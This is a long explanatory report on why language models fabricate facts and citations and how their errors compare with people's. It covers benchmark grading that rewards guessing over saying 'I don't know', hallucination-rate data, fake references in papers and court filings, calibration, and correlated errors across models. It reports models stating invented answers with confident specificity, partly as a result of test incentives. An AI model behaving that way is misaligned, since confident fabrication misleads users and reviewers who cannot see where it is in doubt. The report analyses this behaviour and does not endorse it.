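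A language model can easily learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns. No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model can't identify the correct date that way. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors needn't be about the people mentioned once, because their share only indicates how many others the text left out.

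Data on citations fit this account. Xu and colleagues had 13 models, including GPT-5, generate references in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% were fabricated, depending on the model, and the real references that recurred were to very well-known papers. The fabricated share rose from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. This rise fits the account because newer papers have had less time to appear in other texts. But many 2025 papers came out after the models' training data ended, which would by itself explain the last part of the rise.

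### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain (decline to answer or say "I don't know"), but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 questions out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60. The one that guesses scores about 64 and ranks higher, despite giving about 36 wrong answers. A developer who trains and selects models by such scores will favour the one that guesses.

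Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only when p is above 0.75.

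| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that must be a mistake, since a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, the abstaining model still scores 60 and the guesser falls to −44.

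Some exams for people work similarly, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because grading is then objective, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A penalty that matched the real harm of an error might be ideal, but they consider it impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

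### Is fabrication inevitable?

The 2025 paper limits the conclusion of an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), to models fresh from pretraining. The earlier paper's title is easy to misread as a proof that the problem will never go away. The 2025 paper points out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be useless for most work. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this trade-off formally and shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. An organisation can therefore have fewer fabrications if it accepts more unanswered questions.

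The second half of the argument has weaker support than the first. The survey of benchmarks shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from this incentive. To find out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without penalties for wrong answers.

Letting an LLM tool look things up helps, but the results vary. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, the medical search tool OpenEvidence gave 47 references, all real, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 references were general mentions of a guideline, too vague to count as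 real or invented. Kalai and colleagues say that the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Models answer questions in fields such as law, health and software from memory, without searching (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and abstaining scores zero, which is the t/(1 − t) rule with a threshold of 50%.

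The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

| Model | Setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
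| Gemini 4 Argon | high effort | October 2026 | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

A hallucination rate of 59% means that the model gave false answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not to 59% of all questions. A model that got 95% of questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 5% of its answers would be wrong.

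We can convert the rate into a share of all questions if we also know the net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If h is the hallucination rate, the share of right answers is (net score + h) ÷ (1 + h). Artificial Analysis gives net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5, which leads to these approximate results:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
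|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong | 5% | 17% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 37% | 17% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 65 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 13 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, so it is the better choice if wrong answers carry no penalty. Gemini is better if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, and far better if it loses three times as many. The last row is hypothetical, since either model might have abstained more if it had been told the penalty was 3. For Gemini 4 Argon, wrong answers can't exceed 4% of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's share depends on its accuracy, and would be 24% if it got 60% right.

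These wrong answers aren't all fabrications, because a model can also repeat a false statement from its training text. The rate measures how often a model answers when it should have abstained, which is when fabrication is most likely. It can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement must have come from abstaining more often rather than knowing more. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

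### Confabulation and overconfidence

People also state baseless things without lying, which neurologists call confabulation. Patients with certain kinds of memory damage, such as Korsakoff's syndrome, may describe a visit or a conversation that never took place and believe it happened. Healthy people do something similar when they explain their own choices. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but gave its quality as the reason.

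Human confabulation only partly resembles fabrication by a language model. Healthy people confabulate mostly about their own motives and memories. They rarely invent a volume number and page range for an article that doesn't exist, because they usually notice when they can't remember a reference.

Among people, overconfidence is more common than fabrication. Panko's students, for example, greatly underestimated the chance that their spreadsheets contained an error, but they had not invented the numbers. Students taking exams are in a situation closer to the model's. Kalai and colleagues note that students sometimes bluff on written questions, and suggest that outside school people learn the value of admitting uncertainty, while developers mostly judge models by exams.

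Deliberate invention by people is well documented. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* mentions paper mills, businesses that have produced fake academic papers since the 1960s, often with entirely fabricated references. Invented references in honest work are harder to find. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests they are quite rare and mentions no known reports of them. But Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned long before language models that cited sources could be "occasionally even imaginary", a remark that opens *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*. Xu and colleagues found a paper from a 2022 security conference, held before ChatGPT existed, that cited an article missing from the proceedings it named, though that article may have been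 an unpublished manuscript rather than an invention.

### Misquoted papers and papers that do not exist

Much better data exist on how often people misrepresent real sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims that a paper attributes to a source. It found that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong. In one minor error, a paper mentioned "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, a paper made a firm claim about Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned it. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so language models caused almost none of the errors, and the error rate did not improve over that period.

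*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of references to works that don't exist. The team extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in several databases. Some titles had always failed to match because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, and that share was stable until late 2022. The team treats the rise since then as the share of hallucinated references. This method can't identify individual fabrications, but it allows for ordinary errors that a simple count of unmatched titles would include.

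| What researchers counted | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong quotations in medicine, 1984–2022 | quotation | 8.0% |
| Non-existent references, biology preprints (bioRxiv), August 2025 | reference | 0.21% |
| Non-existent references, medical papers (PubMed Central), August 2025 | reference | 0.27% |
| Non-existent references, physics, mathematics and computing preprints (arXiv), August 2025 | reference | 0.39% |
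| Non-existent references, mostly social science preprints (SSRN), August 2025 | reference | 1.91% |

In medicine, serious misquotations by people were about 30 times as common as non-existent references were in 2025. The units differ slightly, since a paper may quote one reference several times, but that can't explain such a large gap. The comparison doesn't favour models, because they can also misquote real papers, which Zhao and colleagues believe is more common than inventing titles and harder to detect.

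Their audit suggests that language models caused most of the rise. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, and fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing had more non-existent references. They estimate that the four collections had about 147,000 such references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few, scattered among real ones.

A second audit, the one Retraction Watch describes, was by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. It found fabricated references in one in 2,828 medical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Both this audit and Zhao's found a rise, but Topaz's rate is far lower. Zhao's 0.27% is equivalent to about 14 non-existent references per 100 medical papers, compared with about 0.3 per 100 in Topaz's audit for 2025.

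Much of this gap probably comes from how Topaz's team selected references. According to the opening of their letter in *The Lancet*, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to a real record. Most invented papers would have no identifier, so they would be excluded before anyone checked them. Zhao's estimate could also be somewhat high if authors now cite more real works that the databases miss. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the precision of Topaz's automated system as 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated was not.

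Xu and colleagues manually checked 2,530 suspicious references from eight computing conferences and confirmed that 739 were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers a year contained at least one invalid reference. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61%, nearly double the earlier average. Some untraceable references date from before ChatGPT. The increase was smaller than the one Topaz found, partly because Xu's count includes human errors such as the AugMix title.

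Fabrication rates were 14% to 95% when models gave references from memory in Xu's test, compared with 1.9% or less in the published papers in the archives. The archive rates are lower because authors find most references themselves, use tools that search, or remove the fakes.

### Two thousand court cases and no denominator

Charlotin's database is probably the most quoted evidence of fabrication at work. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. It grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

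Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin warns that it doesn't track the larger number of fake citations and uses of AI in court filings. It also omits fabrications that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision.

The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people have used AI in. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 such filings, but only 0.02% of ten million. The growth is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that models fabricate more, that more people use them, that opposing lawyers check more citations, or that judges write about the problem more often. The first explanation is less likely than the others, because hallucination rates have fallen in some new models.

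The database also can't show whether AI is worse than lawyers working without it, because a lawyer who misrepresents a precedent without using AI won't appear in it, however serious the error. The list is still useful for learning what fabrications look like and what happens after someone finds them. For example, the Charlotin entry for *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) lists ten fabrications of case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

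### Missing signs of doubt

*Mata* also shows why readers believe these fabrications. The lawyers had cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations and citations to other cases. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. A person could have forged all this but would have needed days of work and a motive, whereas a model can produce a detailed opinion almost as easily as a vague one.

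People who are unsure tend to show it. In conversation they hesitate or say "I think", and in writing they refer vaguely to "a study from around 2010, by someone at Leeds". When they reconstruct a reference from memory, they often leave the volume number blank or get the format wrong. Readers use these signs to decide what to check. Fabricated text from a model usually lacks them, because the same process produces the format and the content, and the format is much easier to learn. Kalai and colleagues observe that such answers tend to be too specific, giving "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn".

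Prolific authors and web links can be misleading signs that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference named real scientists, those scientists had published 69% more papers than scientists named in comparable real references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a test of older ChatGPT models in which 18% of the fabricated references included a web link, compared with 5% of the real ones.

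Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognise the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Cabanac could tell that something was wrong because the paper was supposed to be his own, an advantage that the journal's reviewers did not have.

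Paper mills fabricate for money, students fabricate under pressure, and some patients sincerely believe what they make up, so fabrication is not unique to models. Models are new in how they bring fabrication into the ordinary work of people who mean to be accurate, often enough to measure and without the usual signs of doubt. A tool can restore some of those signs by abstaining or by showing a confidence level, provided that the level matches how often it is right. Readers can also look up each reference in a minute or two. But no public index covers a false statement about a customer in an internal memo, so a reader who sees no sign of doubt has little reason to check it and no quick way to do so.

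## Where errors fall: predictability, consistency and shared mistakes

When a text shows no sign of doubt, a reader with limited time has to guess where the errors are. With a colleague's work, the guess is often good. An accountant who checks a trainee's tax return will look at the unusual deductions before the addition. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such guesses fail with language models. Their argument rests on three contrasts:

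| | People's errors | Language models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Where they fall | At the edge of what the person knows, in clusters | Scattered across topics |
| When they fall | More often when the person is tired or distracted | At seemingly random times |
| What comes with them | Often an admission of ignorance | The same confidence as a correct answer |

Somebody who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will tend to answer "I don't know" to further questions about calculus. Schneier and Sanders write that a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Organisations have built their controls around the way people make errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make errors when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count the surgical instruments after an operation. Schneier and Sanders accept that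 such controls will work on models to the extent that models make human-like errors, but they think organisations will also need new ones.

The amount of checking needed to catch errors depends heavily on whether they fall in predictable places. Suppose a tool fills in 1,000 fields and gets 20 wrong. If 16 of the errors are in the 100 hardest fields, a reviewer who checks only those fields can find 80% of the errors. If the errors are scattered at random, checking 100 fields will find about two.

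### Models' errors cluster in unexpected places

Schneier and Sanders gave examples of the first contrast but did not measure it. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, have since compared thousands of wrong answers by people and models. They used ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The human answers came from an earlier study with more than 1,700 participants. The model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort, meaning how much reasoning it writes out before it answers.

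For each puzzle, the researchers had a short program that applies the correct rule. They asked another language model to change a few lines to make the program produce a particular wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the people's wrong answers and 51% to 63% of the models', depending on the model and its settings. Many errors by both people and models therefore look like the result of a nearly correct rule. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer fits a rule that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Relying on the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error for people (45% of the errors the method could reproduce) and for every model setting (43% to 64%).

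The order of the examples affected people and models differently. When people's rules fitted only some of the examples, they fitted the first ones more than twice as often as the last ones, perhaps because people settled on a rule early and stopped checking. GPT-OSS-120B's rules also tended to fit the first examples at high effort, but at medium effort they tended to fit the last ones. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean that the same puzzles were hard for both. Between models it was 0.49 to 0.82, though some of those comparisons were between two settings of the same model.

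The models' errors followed patterns and fell on particular puzzles, which is evidence that they were not random. But the errors that the method could not reproduce may be more haphazard, and the researchers removed answers with only one or two wrong squares because those were probably slips. The strongest models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so the errors they still make at work will be of other kinds.

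Newer models' errors cluster in tests with pictures. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models got between 4.6% and 27.5% of the counting questions right. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. An organisation that uses a tool to count pallets in warehouse photographs therefore knows where to look for errors. It needs test results to know this, because most people would expect counting to be easy.

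Schneier and Sanders were right that a reviewer's intuition is a poor guide to a model's errors, though those errors are less random than they seemed. Reviewers can rely somewhat less on intuition if they have a record of the tool's errors, sorted by type of task. They need to update the record when the model changes, because models with similar overall scores on *HumanSightBench* often had different weaknesses.

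The second contrast, about timing, is partly right. A model does not get tired, and the thousandth invoice of the day is no harder for it than the first if each starts a new session. But other conditions change its error rate in predictable ways. GPT-OSS-120B solved 72% of the puzzles at high effort, 51% at medium and 25% at low. Task length can also matter, as it did for the running totals in Sinha's experiment. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention that some models lose track of facts in the middle of long documents. An employer can look up the effort setting and the length of a document, but most have no way to look up how little a clerk has slept.

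### Right most of the time, but not every time

A tool can also answer a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by putting each question to a model several times. It used 544 questions that people find easy, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

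The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model had to get all four variants right on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers. The five passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Smaller, cheaper models did far worse, and one passed only 18.6%.

The compounding formula gives the fall to expect if errors are independent. A model that gets 97% of answers right would then get all 16 in a family right only 61% of the time, and about 52 of the 136 families would contain an error. The best models failed only about 19, so their errors were concentrated in a minority of families. Even in those families the models were usually right, because 3% of all answers is about 65 errors, or three or four per failed family. One success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

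Most people could not be perfectly consistent either. A person with a 1% error rate, the low end of Panko's range for simple but nontrivial actions, would get 16 answers in a row right about 85% of the time if the errors were independent. The fall from 97% to 86% is a good reason to keep supervising a tool after it passes one demonstration, but it does not show that models are less consistent than people.

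The percentages don't carry over to ordinary work either, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% were about position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% were miscounts. Since 58% of the questions included a picture, the error rate on those questions was at least about twice the rate on text-only questions. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

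### Twenty attempts at one analysis

Pass rates treat every failure alike, but some errors are much larger than others. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured the size of errors by giving a model the task from a 2016 statistics competition. Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had each written a program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had generated the outcomes by computer, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times and ran the 20 scripts it wrote.

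They expressed each script's typical error in standard deviations of the outcome, a unit in which 0.8 already counts as a large effect.

| Result | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Comparable with mid-ranking human entries | 8 |
| Worse than most human entries, but not extreme | 4 |
| Typical error of 3 standard deviations or more | 5 |
| Did not run | 3 |

In the five extreme cases, the typical errors were about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. The human teams' typical errors differed by only about 0.03. None of the model's scripts matched the best human entries, although those were ten years old.

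The spread of results is more informative than the average error, which would be about 19 billion standard deviations for the 17 scripts that ran and would not describe any of them. Someone who asks for a single script has roughly a two in five chance of getting a decent one and the same chance of getting a useless one. Perrett and colleagues consider this inconsistency a more serious problem than the lower average, since people expect an expert to be reliable.

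The failures were less random than they appear from the numbers. All eight decent scripts used an existing software package for the difficult statistics. The five extreme ones all tried to program a different method from scratch and made conceptual errors, such as giving extra weight to the observations they estimated worst. An instruction to use tested packages might have prevented most of the damage. Perrett and colleagues object that writing such instructions takes expertise, so the credit would belong to the person who wrote them. That is a fair point about the model's ability, but an office choosing a tool can include its own rules in the standing instructions.

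This comparison also sets drafts against finished work. The teams could test and revise their programs before entering one, while three of the model's scripts did not run, which suggests that it had not tested them. The human results also vary between teams that chose to compete, whereas the model's vary between repeated attempts by one system. A closer comparison would have the same statisticians start from scratch several times.

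Larger errors are also easier to notice. Anyone who looked at an estimate of 219 billion standard deviations would throw it away. However, a reader would have no reason to suspect that the range a script gave for its estimate was too narrow. A 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time, but nearly all of the model's ranges did so less often. Many human entries had the same fault to a lesser degree.

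### Does a model know when it is wrong?

Ranges that are too narrow are one form of poor calibration. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. If a well-calibrated tool marks 100 answers "80% sure", about 80 will be correct. The third contrast implies that models cannot be well calibrated, because it describes them as equally confident in everything.

When researchers ask models to state their confidence as a number, most give lower numbers for the answers they get wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. The models were still overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat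 underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known about in people since the 1970s.

In one set, the models had to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live and estimate the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was below 10%. Over the whole set, models that write out their reasoning had confidence closer to their actual scores. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models.

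ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, included a person in their test. They scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the person 0.105, but five of the models did worse than the guesser. The human baseline is weak, since it consists of one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared models with more people over five studies and also found their confidence judgements about equally accurate. One difference was that the models did not consistently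 revise their estimates after attempting a task. People who have just struggled through a test usually know that it went badly.

A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge writers' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence mostly reflected which model had answered.

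The third contrast therefore holds for a model's ordinary prose, which seldom shows doubt unless someone asks for it, but fails for many models when they have to state a probability. Before using these probabilities to decide what to check, an organisation should test them on its own work, for example by taking a few hundred items with known answers and checking whether the answers marked 90% are right more often than those marked 60%.

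### Ten thousand invoices

Even a perfect record of where one tool makes errors leaves open whether the errors will come one at a time or all together. Errors are correlated if they tend to occur together because they share a cause. Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a month with an error rate of 2%. If the errors are independent, the average is 200 a month, and the standard deviation, which measures the usual distance from the average, is

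√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

Nearly every month will have between 170 and 230 errors.

Now suppose all the errors have a single cause. Each month there is a 2% chance that something, such as an update to the model, makes the tool misread the date on every invoice, and otherwise it makes no errors. The average is still 200, but the standard deviation is

10,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 1,400

In 49 months out of 50 there are no errors, and in the other month there are 10,000.

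Most real cases lie in between. If ρ is the correlation between errors on any two invoices, n is the number of invoices and p is the error rate, the standard deviation is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Average errors a month | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 141 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,400 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large, because each invoice has 9,999 others to share its error with.

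Shared errors are worse when harm grows faster than the number of errors. An accounts department that can correct 200 invoices a month may take years to correct 10,000, and by then some suppliers may have gone out of business. Shared errors are also easy to miss in a trial. A one-month test of the tool whose errors all have a single cause has a 98% chance of finding no errors.

Shared errors are better in other ways. One change to the tool can prevent the shared error from happening again, whereas 200 unrelated errors take 200 corrections, and next month there will be 200 more. The shared error is also easier to find, since a careful look at any single invoice from the bad month will reveal it. With independent errors, a sample of 50 invoices would contain one on average.

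People's errors can share a cause too. Twenty clerks who learned from the same faulty manual will all apply the wrong tax rate. But they differ in training, habits and attention, so one of them may notice that the rate looks odd. A company that gives all its invoices to one tool is closer to having a single clerk process them all, and its suppliers and auditors may be using the same model.

### Independent authors, shared mistakes

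One defence against errors is to have several people or systems do the same work separately and take the majority answer. If three each have an error rate of 2% and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same item only about 0.12% of the time. Engineers once hoped to make software for aircraft and power stations more reliable this way, by having separate teams write versions of the same program.

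*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. The programs were reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of the students had mishandled the same cases in the geometry, such as three points in a straight line. Their errors were not independent, even though they worked separately, because they were all solving the same problem and some parts of it were harder than others.

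Developers train different language models on much of the same text, and the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying models from two suppliers therefore protects against errors less than it seems to, and it may protect even less as models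 improve.

Agreement was higher still on a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

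Random choice is a weak baseline for these figures, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting. People who get a question wrong probably also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Errors in the answer key would also raise the agreement, as they may have done in the knee-surgery study. The failure of the majority vote does not depend on either comparison, but a vote that includes weak models could lose to the best model even without shared errors.

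Schneier and Sanders suggest another kind of vote, in which one model answers several slightly different wordings of the same question. This should help with errors that a model makes only some of the time, like those in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the best models were usually right even in the families they failed. It will help little with the 461 pictures that eight models misread in every run. Using a second model to check the first has the same limit.

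### Measuring error consistency

Two workers who are both right 90% of the time will agree on most items simply because both are usually right. To find out whether they fail on the same items, researchers subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The result is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing people with image-recognition models:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

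Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, the expected agreement is

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose a person and a tool each do the same 1,000 items and get 900 right. If their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 82%, with both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%. The table compares independent errors with partly shared ones.

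| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 92% |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0 | 0.56 |

A κ of 1 means that two respondents failed on exactly the same items, and a negative κ means that they shared fewer failures than expected by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) describes κ as showing whether a model and people find the same items hard, regardless of how accurate the model is. Kim and colleagues note that κ ignores whether two wrong answers are the same, so it complements their own measure, which looks only at items that both models got wrong.

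*LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for image-recognition models and people. Language models may differ, though the weak correlation between people and models on the ARC puzzles also suggests limited overlap in errors. A low κ is favourable for an organisation that plans to have people review a tool's work. With the accuracies in the table, a κ between 0.15 and 0.45 would mean that the person was also wrong on about 24 to 50 of the 100 items that the tool got wrong. The person would have got the rest right working alone, but reviewing an existing answer is a different task.

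## Review and double-checking: how many errors they catch

People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them afterwards. Panko puts their accuracy at 95% to 99% when they write, calculate or fill in spreadsheet cells. Their detection rate, which is the share of existing errors that a check finds, is much lower:

| Check | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Proofreading for simple spelling errors | 81% |
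| Proofreading for more complex spelling errors | 66% |
| Inspecting a spreadsheet (nine experiments, over 1,000 people) | 60% |
| Inspecting a program alone | 20% to 40% |

These averages hide large differences in how often reviewers catch different errors. In one experiment, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty, and nobody found them all. Fewer than 10% of the developers found each of the three hardest errors, and more than 40% missed even the simplest ones.

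Single inspectors miss so much that software companies inspect code in teams of three to five or more. Suppose each inspector works separately and finds 30% of the errors. If every error is equally hard to find, the chance that three inspectors all miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the team finds 66%. But suppose half the errors are easy, so that each inspector has a 55% chance of finding them, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Each inspector still finds 30% on average, but the team finds fewer:

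| Inspectors | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |

In the second case, five inspectors find nearly all the easy errors but miss 77% of the hard ones, and a sixth inspector would find few more.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the patient's chart. In a primed check, the first nurse states the dose and the second confirms it, which makes it easy for both to make the same error.

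The evidence that double-checking works is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review from 2019, found insufficient evidence that it leads to fewer errors or less harm than a single check. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 29% fewer errors with double-checking (2.12 per 1,000 medicines, compared with 2.98 without), but the researchers doubted that the difference was large enough to matter to patients.

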